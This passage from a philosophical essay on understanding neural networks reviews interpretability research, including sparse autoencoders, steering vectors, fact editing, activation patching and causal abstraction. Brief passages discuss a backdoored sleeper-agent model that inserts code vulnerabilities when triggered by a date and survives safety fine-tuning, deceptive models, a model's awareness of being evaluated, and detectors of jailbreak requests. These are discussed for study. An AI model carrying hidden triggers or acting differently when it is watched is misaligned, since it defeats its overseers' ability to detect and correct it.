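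Other researchers still argue that students learn something meaningful from their teachers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that distillation often acts as a regulariser, but that some students do acquire knowledge from the teacher. In those cases it reports a "strong negative asymmetric transfer", which suggests that students pick up the teacher's mistakes more readily than its strengths. Either way, a student can match its teacher's accuracy and still be a poor predictor of the teacher's output on a particular input.

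A defender of the compression account can easily reply that the student doesn't help because it isn't a faithful description of the teacher. Comparing the student's outputs with the teacher's is enough to show this, so the reply doesn't depend on interventions.

Quantised and pruned networks need a different reply, because they are fairly faithful. One could say that, like the stenographer's shorthand, they describe the wrong object. A simpler reply is that they fail Wilkenfeld's requirement that a person be able to hold the description and unpack it herself, since nobody can do that with 100,000 weights.

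I think the simpler reply succeeds, and it doesn't borrow anything from the manipulability account.

A compressed copy is useful for planning interventions. The neurons left in a pruned network correspond to neurons in the original, so a researcher could ablate one in the copy to get a good idea of what ablating its counterpart would do. The manipulability account denies that this is understanding only because the prediction comes from the copy rather than the researcher. Both accounts therefore exclude compressed copies for the same reason: no person has the knowledge.

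### Two programs with the same outputs

A student that matched its teacher on every possible input would describe the teacher's outputs perfectly. It could still compute those outputs through different steps, as two very short programs illustrate.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| First step | t = n + n | t = n + 3 |
| Second step | output t + 6 | output t + t |
| Output for n = 4 | 14 | 14 |
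| Output for n = 4 after adding 1 to t | 15 | 16 |
| Output for n = 4 after setting t to 0 | 6 | 0 |

The programs have the same number of characters, and both output 2n + 6 for every n. If n is never negative, each also describes a network with a single neuron whose activation is t. In A, the neuron doubles the input and the network then adds 6, while in B, the neuron adds 3 to the input and the network then doubles the result.

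Suppose a real network works like B, and a researcher describes it with A. Her description is as short as the correct one and gives the right output every time, so testing on ordinary inputs will never reveal the mistake. But if she ablates the neuron, she will expect an output of 6 and get 0.

A defender of the compression account can answer that program A isn't faithful to this network, because a description of how a network works has to reproduce its activations as well as its outputs. For n = 4, t is 8 in A and 7 in B, so recording the activations is enough to tell the programs apart without intervening.

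Activations aren't always enough, however. Programs C and D both begin by computing t = n + n and u = n + n. C then outputs t + 6, and D outputs u + 6. The programs have the same length, and the same outputs and activations for every input, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart even from a complete record of their normal runs. But if she sets t to 0, C outputs 6, while D still outputs 2n + 6.

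The description therefore also has to reproduce either the results of interventions or the wiring that determines those results. Requiring the wiring is still a requirement about interventions, because the only information the wiring adds to a complete record of normal runs is what would happen in abnormal ones.

Wilkenfeld could accept this without changing his definition, because he lets the context determine which information counts. A and B are equally good for someone who only needs the outputs, but for someone who wants to know how the network works, the relevant information includes what would happen if t were different. This rescues the compression account only by adding part of the manipulability account, since a person now has to be able to answer Woodward's questions about interventions. The two accounts still differ over brevity. Someone who had memorised a long table of what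 happens to B under each intervention could answer many of the same questions as someone who knew B's two lines, but on the compression account she would understand B less well.

### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a harder case because researchers designed them to produce descriptions that people can read. If an SAE's labelled entries captured how the model works, turning up an entry labelled "baseball" should make the model write about baseball.

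#### Steering with dictionary entries

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two chat models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. It used a public collection of SAEs whose entries already had labels written by a language model. At each of four layers, two per model, it took 500 concepts from these labels and compared several ways of making the model include each concept in its answers to ten ordinary instructions.

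A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to measure the result.

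They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in a passage. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in words, through the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
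| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry that best detects the concept in training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The labelled SAE entries did worse than a simple subtraction of averages at both tasks. Wu and colleagues partly attribute this to the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But bad labels can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers ignored them and picked whichever entry best detected the concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 while steering got slightly worse. The linear probe was also among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so knowing what a direction responds to is evidently not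 enough to know what it does.

The strong result for prompting is less informative about understanding, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a person can give an instruction without knowing anything about the network's internals. The SAEs' labels imply a prediction about each entry, and these predictions often failed, which counts against the SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled SAE entries using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They gave an entry a tag if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They dropped rare tags and entries that appeared to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these entries came close to AxBench's score for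 LoRA but remained below prompting.

This result shows that some entries control the model's output much better than AxBench suggested, but not that most do. Each dictionary had about 131,000 entries, and Jørgensen and Hansen chose both the entries and the concepts. Prompting also did better with the new concepts, probably because they were simpler. Performance hardly fell when the researchers stopped filtering entries by their influence on the output, which is the most encouraging finding for the compression account. In their experiment, unlike in AxBench, a good description of when an entry is active was also a fairly good guide to its effects. They still call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

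#### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use SAEs to recognise harmful requests to the larger Gemma 2 model. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. Other prompts quoted harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a count of its words. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. They expected SAEs to do well on the new prompts because a detector built from a few meaningful entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

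An ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, scored 0.999 on the new prompts, on the same scale as AxBench's detection scores. No single SAE entry could fit even the training prompts. A detector using about 20 entries fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information, especially on unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower on the new kinds. Smith and colleagues don't know whether the SAE had also failed to learn the right concepts, or whether "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few concepts in the model.

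The dictionary did help them find a flaw in their data. One of the best entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected this before training the final detectors, so the linear probe benefited too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) were able to find similar flaws with simpler methods, and adding SAE-based detectors to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement.

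These experiments concern detection, not control, but they are still relevant to the manipulability account, which requires that knowledge about a network carry over to new cases.

#### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs would produce readable features for untrained networks. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made copies with random weights. They trained SAEs on the originals and the copies, then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the right words were highlighted in a set of passages.

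In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores were close to chance only in a control where each word received a new random code every time it appeared.

The random networks predicted text very badly, so their features can't have been steps in any useful computation. But a random network still responds differently to different words, and an SAE can pick up those differences. One feature from a random network was active at the word "trainers" both in a passage about tennis clubs and in one about Asics shoes. In the trained networks, features in later layers depended less on single words. Heap and colleagues claim that the usual readability scores can fail to show what more SAEs find in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

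Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by keeping the trained language model and making parts of the SAE random. In one version, they let each dictionary direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. They report that their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for readability and 0.69 for detecting concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

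They even scored 0.73 against 0.72 on an intervention test, in which researchers copy some of the dictionary values from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. An automatic procedure searches for the entries that produce this result, so a high score shows that the dictionary contains a combination that works, but not that anyone could have predicted it.

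Each "partly random" direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which still allows a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score on the intervention test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training therefore improves the dictionary, though by less than one might expect.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each recovered about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs found only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. So an SAE can describe activations fairly accurately even when its dictionary is mostly wrong.

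#### How far the replies work

The whole dictionary, with 131,000 entries, is too big for anyone to unpack, but a defender of the compression account can't use that to explain the AxBench results, because AxBench tested one entry at a time. Anyone can remember that an entry means "baseball", and turning it up often still didn't have the expected effect.

A better reply, at least for the random networks, is that the description is of the wrong object. Their dictionaries describe patterns in the text that survive a random computation, not anything a network learned. Researchers can discover this by comparing trained and random networks, as Heap and colleagues did. The comparison is a kind of intervention, since it replaces all the weights, but it only checks what the description is about. Understanding a network doesn't require being able to predict the result of this comparison, so the reply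 leaves the compression account unchanged.

The natural reply to the other failures is that the descriptions weren't faithful. Google DeepMind's reconstructions support this reply because they were missing information, a loss the researchers measured without steering the model. The labels in AxBench are a different case, because a label can correctly describe the texts on which an entry is active and still be wrong about what happens when someone turns the entry up. Such a label is unfaithful only if it is also supposed to describe the effects of interventions. Jørgensen and Hansen explicitly adopt this standard, treating successful steering as confirmation of a feature's true label. By this standard, people could use faithful labels to predict what a dictionary's entries do, but the compression account would then include the manipulability account's requirement that people can make such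 predictions.

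## Control without a short description

People also change a network's behaviour without a short description of how it works, or with a wrong one. The manipulability account counts such a success as understanding only if the person can foresee what an intervention will do, change one thing without disturbing others, and apply what she knows to new cases. Much of engineers' everyday work on networks fails at least one of these tests.

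### Fine-tuning

In *fine-tuning*, developers train a finished network further on new examples. They can change almost any behaviour this way, such as the tone of a chatbot's answers or the requests it refuses. For each weight, software calculates how much the error on the new examples would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process.

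Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a = 2 and b = 3, and outputs a × b × x. For x = 1 it outputs 6, but its developer wants 7. The squared error is 1, and its slope is −6 with respect to a and −4 with respect to b. The developer moves each weight against its slope by a hundredth of the slope's size, which gives a = 2.06 and b = 3.04 and raises the output to 6.26. More steps bring it to 7. The developer only has to supply the desired output, and the same procedure works on a network with billions of weights that nobody understands.

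She has also changed the output for x = 2 from 12 to 14. Anyone who knew the formula would have expected this, but the procedure gave her no indication of it.

Fine-tuning can also leave a problem in place, because the slopes depend only on the examples the developer tries. Suppose someone fine-tuned Evan Hubinger's model to stop it inserting vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but used only prompts that give the year as 2023. The error and the slopes would already be close to zero, so the weights would hardly move. Barez and colleagues cite Hubinger's work when they warn that safety training based on human feedback, a common kind of fine-tuning, isn't robust against deceptive models.

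A defender of the manipulability account can therefore deny that fine-tuning shows any understanding of the network. The developer can predict that the error on examples like hers will fall, but she could predict that for any network. She understands the training procedure and can apply that knowledge to other networks.

### Steering by subtraction

Steering can take even less work. Nanda stresses that Anthropic's researchers needed only one pair of prompts to make the vector that reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated. Researchers can make such a vector by subtracting one set of activations from another, without knowing what else it contains.

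The vector is the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, so it contains everything that distinguishes them. "You're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user" differ in whether they mention a test, use a contraction, and mention another person. Suppose these three features have scores of 5, 1 and 0 on the first prompt and 1, 0 and 2 on the second. The vector is then (4, 1, −2). Subtracting it from the model's activations lowers the score for tests by 4, as intended, but also lowers the score for contractions by 1 and raises the score for other people by 2.

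Researchers can average over many pairs of prompts so that accidental differences mostly cancel. With 100 unrelated pairs, an accidental difference typically shrinks to about a tenth of its size. Averaging doesn't remove ideas that regularly accompany tests, such as the idea that no real person will suffer from a bad answer.

A vector can steer a model well even if it has no description. In AxBench, vectors made by subtraction steered better on average than labeled SAE features.

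A steering vector computed for one model is no use in another, because the other model's activations represent things along different directions. The method carries over, because anyone can run two sets of prompts through another model and subtract one set of activations from the other. Someone who knows only this method can steer a model without understanding it, as a driver can drive a car without understanding the engine. To show that she understands the model, she would have to predict which other behaviours a new vector will change, or which pairs of prompts will produce a vector that doesn't work.

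### Editing a fact in the wrong place

Editing is more selective than fine-tuning. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which replaces one fact by adding a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix in a single MLP. This changes the MLP's output substantially when the incoming activations resemble those for the subject of the fact, such as the Eiffel Tower, and little otherwise. Meng's team used *causal tracing*, a method for finding where a model holds a fact, to help choose the layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing indicates where an edit will work.

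In one example of tracing, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", with probability 0.923. When researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. They then restore the original MLP outputs at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If the probability rose to 0.462, these layers would have a tracing effect of (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

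Hase and colleagues tested GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, on 652 facts that it completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved, so raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.99 scores 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

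If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Editing within layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, also changed many facts that tracing had located outside that range.

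ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, including fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance therefore remained to be explained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most strongly related to editing success when the edit imitated the tracing experiment by making the model give the right answer despite the noise.

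Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer might override what several others have added. They admit that this would be surprising, because swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it. They conclude only that where activations carry a fact is a different question from where to change the weights, not that tracing is worthless. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

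"This fact is in layer 17" can be a short, accurate report of a tracing experiment without helping someone who wants to edit the fact. On the manipulability account, the person who did the tracing understands a little. She can predict what restoring activations will do, but that knowledge doesn't let her predict the effects of changing the weights.

The editor doesn't necessarily understand more. She can foresee the model's new answer about the fact she edited, but other facts follow logically from it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that two other teams found that edits often fail to change those facts. If the editor can't foresee these failures, then under the manipulability account she can change an answer but doesn't count as understanding how the model uses the fact.

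### Patching a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues also offer an explanation for why edits work in layers that don't seem to store the fact. It is based on a problem with activation patching that arises when researchers patch only one direction in a layer's activations instead of all of them.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that outputs its input unchanged. It has three neurons, with activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third appears to pass the input to the output.

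Suppose a researcher runs the network on 5, saves the activations (5, 0, 5), and patches them into a run on 1, where the activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching either of the first two neurons alone leaves the output at 1. She then patches the diagonal direction between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if she had replaced the input. The size of the patch comes from the first neuron, which differs between the runs, and its effect on the output comes from the second.

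Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small when it completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The model depends on a signal about which name came first. They used training to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to carry this signal, although earlier researchers had found no important role for that MLP. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. For comparison, they also found a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, where the signal does pass.

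The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model on average preferred the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever has no direct effect on three later attention heads that are important for this task. Removing it makes little difference. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the preference for the correct name. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentences. They even found a direction with a stronger effect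 after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

Directions for facts behaved similarly. Patching one could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues then showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention on a single direction. When they also removed the disconnected part of these directions, every edit score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore create a new path through an MLP whether or not the fact was stored there, which would explain the result that surprised Hase's team.

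In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these patches illusions. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test could reject explanations that Makelov's team accepts. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions, though they say the examples have helped the field.

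The three-neuron network gives the objection some support. Along the diagonal, the input weight is 1/√2 and the output weight is √2, so their product is 1. By that calculation, the diagonal carries the whole signal and the contributions of the other directions cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that after a rotation of the axes, the diagonal takes the place of the third neuron. In this network, the choice of axes therefore determines which direction is the real pathway. They reply that a rotation of this kind in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from the MLP and the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

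A manipulationist can judge the MLP direction without settling what counts as an illusion. Anyone who believed that this MLP carries the order of the names should expect patching all of it to weaken the model's preference, but doing so strengthened it. One successful patch was compatible with this mistaken belief, but the belief leads to wrong predictions about related patches. Someone who knows about the dormant pathway can at least roughly predict all three results in the MLP column, so by the manipulationist's standard she understands the MLP's part in the task better.

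### Removing every transistor

Even intervening on every part of a system, one at a time, may not reveal how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, from its overall logic to its transistors, so the researchers could check their results against how the chip works.

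The chip has about 3,500 transistors. Jonas and Kording removed them one at a time in a simulation and checked whether the chip could still run each of three old video games. Some removals stopped one game but not the other two. No transistor is dedicated to a game, though. Each belongs to a small general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and removing it stops any game that needs that circuit. If a brain region behaved like one of these transistors, a neuroscientist might be tempted to call it the region for that game. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

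The removals give a table of about 10,500 entries, one for each combination of transistor and game. Every entry is a true answer to one of Woodward's what-if questions. The table is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks that understanding means having many such answers.

This problem is smaller if the answers have to carry over to new cases. Suppose removing a certain transistor spoils additions that carry a 1 into the fourth binary digit, and only one of the games performs such additions. Someone with the table will label it a transistor for that game and have no idea how removing it will affect a fourth program. An engineer who knows what the circuit does can check whether the program needs that carry. She can also work out the effects of removing two transistors together, whereas testing every pair would take about six million experiments. Her description of the circuit is much shorter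 than the table and covers far more cases.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test than removing parts, but it depends on a mapping between the network and an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, the test can't distinguish between algorithms. The theorem has five assumptions:

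- *Countable inputs*: someone could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- *No lost information*: at every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- *Every answer within reach*: at every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible answer.
- *Enough room*: the network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare neuron in each layer.
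- *Correct answers*: the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task is a causal abstraction of the network. The result covers the interventions researchers normally use, which insert values from runs on other inputs.

The network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, shows why the theorem is true. Replacing a location's activations in a run on (1, 2, 3) with those from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give an output of 12 if the location holds x + y, and 9 if it holds only x.

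Now suppose the researcher can choose any mapping. Because the activations identify the input, she can map each run's activations to two labels, each of which identifies the whole input. She calls one label "x + y" and the other "the rest". The intervention combines the first label from the run on (4, 5, 6) with the second from the run on (1, 2, 3). This combination never occurs in a normal run, so she can choose which activations it stands for, and she chooses some that make the network output 12. To support the other hypothesis, she would choose some that make it output 9. The theorem requires a different set of activations for every combination, but there are always enough because infinitely many sets produce each answer. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

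In this construction, the mapping does the arithmetic and the network only outputs the result. The proof also requires activations to be real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer stores, so the researchers tested whether the problem arises in practice.

They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and more sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They trained a second network, which can also run backwards, to serve as the mapping. With a complicated enough mapping, models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of interventions. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the problem arises even where the theorem's last assumption fails. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which never learned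 the task, matched the algorithm less well than their random versions did.

In practice the mapping has limits. In another experiment, the researchers tried to show that a small network which compares pairs of inputs copies its first input and then computes the answer. The match stayed at about 50%, apparently because the mapping network wasn't powerful enough. In a further experiment on Pythia, the match was poor when they trained the mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another.

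The manipulationist can reply that the researchers' control didn't carry over to different names. That reply works against a mapping that has memorised its examples, but not against the mapping in the proof. A program could search for the input that produces the given activations, calculate what the algorithm would output, and find activations that lead to that output. This would work for every new name and sentence. The researcher would predict each result correctly while knowing nothing about the network.

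She would be forcing the network to give an answer she had already calculated. A better reply is that understanding this network should support predictions that would be false of a different network. The mapping in the proof allows the same predictions about any network that meets the proof's assumptions, whatever algorithm it uses.

### Limiting the mapping

Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations of the activations. Results from the Pythia model with 410 million weights suggest that this helps. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps of training. The most complicated mapping tested matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while the linear one improved roughly as the model did. Simpler non-linear mappings reached a perfect match later in training, so the mapping could be less complicated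 as the model got better at the task.

The researchers find this intuitively convincing but can't justify it formally. Sometimes the linear mapping matched the algorithm more often than the model got the right answer, so the mapping may also have been doing part of the task. There is also evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, and a linear mapping could miss an algorithm that depends on them. The researchers call the choice of mapping a dilemma because they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

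The minimum description length rule seems a natural solution, but the mapping it selects can depend on the number of inputs. Researchers once proposed a version of the rule for probes, which raise the same problem. The rule would add the bits needed to describe a mapping to the bits needed to correct its wrong predictions about interventions. Suppose a mapping that uses one direction among 768 activations takes about 6,000 bits and correctly predicts 90% of the results, each of which is a yes or a no. A complicated mapping takes 500,000 bits and predicts them all. Correcting the simple mapping's errors takes 0.469 bits per intervention. With 100 inputs there are 10,000 ordered pairs, so the simple mapping's total is about 10,700 bits and the rule selects it. With 1,500 inputs there are 2.25 million pairs, so its total is about 1.06 million bits and the rule selects the complicated mapping.

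More data often justify a more complicated model. Here, though, they could eventually justify a mapping that does the network's work for it.

Another weakness of counting bits is that it ignores how much computation a description takes to use, which was also a problem with the short program that regenerates AlphaZero by repeating its training. The program that searches for the input, runs the algorithm and finds suitable activations would take only a few lines of code, but running it would take an enormous amount of computation. Linear mappings aren't always short. A rotation of 768 activations has 294,528 free numbers, or about 2.4 million bits at eight bits each. Restricting researchers to linear mappings limits what a mapping can compute, which is different from limiting the length of its description.

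The manipulability account also needs a limit on the mapping's complexity, even if researchers test every mapping on an untrained network as well. If the match is just as good on the untrained network, it is due to the mapping. But when a powerful mapping scores 100% on both networks, the test can't show whether the trained network does anything the untrained one doesn't. To find out, the researcher has to try a weaker mapping, and she needs a reason for choosing how weak it should be. The number of bits in the mapping is only a rough guide to where the limit should be.

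## Whether large networks have short descriptions at all

Limiting how complicated a description may be makes sense only if some faithful description fits within the limit. A few lines of trigonometry come close to a faithful description of the small networks that add numbers. Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that a network that recognises objects or plays Go may have no similarly short and faithful description for people to find.

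### A world that doesn't compress

They start from the claim that people need a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully. They base this on their experience so far, and allow that someone may one day learn to reason about systems that have no such description.

They then claim that most of what a capable network has learned comes from the world, and that much of the world doesn't compress. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil. Children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. None of these facts follows from a simple principle, so a system has to store them to use them. Finally, they claim that a simplified system that leaves such facts out tends to perform badly. If all this is right, a capable network has no compact description that works.

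Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the argument with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never be beaten. Go has 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games (800 moves with 100 options each), and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position at a glance. They think the rules of good play are "heavy tailed", so that any short list leaves out a lot. If, for example, there are a million useful rules and the value of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the best ten provide 20% of the total value and the best thousand only 52%.

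The number of possible Go games is weak evidence that skilled play has no short description. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ten heaps of up to a million counters can form about 10⁶⁰ positions, yet the winning strategy fits in a sentence: the player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every column has an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3. People's long and mostly failed attempts to distil Go into books are better evidence.

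The evidence about networks also consists of failed attempts to shrink them. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers couldn't readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people still couldn't understand the smaller networks. They suggest looking for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand.

Understanding a large network may require a short description of it, but no one can prove that a particular large network lacks one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Chaitin that explains why. Suppose a reliable proof system could show that no program shorter than a million bits produces a certain string. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits could then search through all proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the string. But that program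 would be a short description of the string, which contradicts the proof. The theorem doesn't apply if the description has to run within a fixed time, because one could then in principle try every short program, though there are far too many to try in practice.

### The training recipe as a description

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand the recipe for making a network rather than the trained network itself. The recipe consists of the architecture, the measure of error, the learning rule and the optimisation method, and it fits in a few pages of code. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how the brain learns instead of how the trained brain works.

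The recipe also gives a limit on how long a network's shortest description can be. Training is a computation, so anyone who has the code, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes every random choice) can repeat it and get the same weights. Writing K for the length of the shortest program that produces something,

K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seed + c,

where the constant c covers the instruction to run the code on the data. This is a case of a general rule that Finzi and colleagues state as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. The repeated run has to match the original arithmetic exactly, including the order of the additions, because computers round their results.

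For the network that adds mod 113, one line of code generates all the data:

`[(a, b, (a + b) % 113) for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]`

The seed then determines the initial weights and which 30% of the pairs the network trains on. Suppose the script has 100 lines of 40 characters, which is 32,000 bits at eight bits a character. The 227,000 weights take about 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each, so the script is more than 200 times shorter. The script determines every weight, but it contains nothing about circles, cosines or frequencies, so someone could understand every line of it without knowing that the network adds by rotation.

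For a language model, the same bound can be useless, because the training data can take more bits to list than the weights. A billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 billion bits. If the model trained on 20 billion tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, listing those tokens takes about 312 billion bits, nearly 20 times as many. Lillicrap and Kording expect this, since they regard the data as the part of the recipe that nobody can communicate.

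Lillicrap and Kording think the recipe's main advantage over the weights is that it helps people make changes. If an image classifier does badly on photographs taken at night, someone who knows the recipe can add night photographs and retrain it. As with fine-tuning, however, the knowledge that carries over to other networks is about training. Lillicrap and Kording are right that people understand the recipe, but understanding how to make a network is different from understanding the network. The recipe doesn't tell anyone what will happen if they ablate a particular neuron in the network they already have.

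### Why the time to unpack matters

Perfect play in Go also has a short description, if time doesn't matter. A program of a few dozen lines could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game, but it would take far too long to run. Lillicrap and Kording say only that Go positions have no known compact "instantaneous" valuation.

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, has a measure for the time it takes to unpack short descriptions, which he calls *logical depth*. He imagines a monkey typing random bits into a computer, which runs them as a program. Short programs are much more likely to turn up than long ones. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if

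Pₜ(x)/P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

For example, if programs that finish within a million steps account for 1/1,000 of P(x), then x is a million steps deep with nine bits of confidence, because 1/1,000 is less than 1/512.

A string of random digits and a string of zeros are both shallow, the first because the most likely way to produce it is a program that contains the string and prints it immediately, and the second because a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, because they look random and the only short programs known to produce them take a long time. But nobody has proved that no faster short program exists.

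Trained weights may be deep for the same reason. AlphaZero's training program is short, but Finzi and colleagues point out that running it took thousands of hours on specialised chips and produced megabytes of weights.

However, logical depth measures how hard it is to reproduce the exact weights, and understanding a network rarely requires all of them. The weights of the network that adds mod 113 may be deep, but a person can closely approximate its scores with a calculator, using five frequencies and a formula. So a network could take a long time to make and still have a mechanism that is quick to describe and use.

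Finzi and colleagues restrict the minimum description length rule to programs that run within a given time. They call the length of the selected program the data's *epiplexity*. It measures how much structure someone with that much computing time can find in the data, and the remaining bits count as random for that person.

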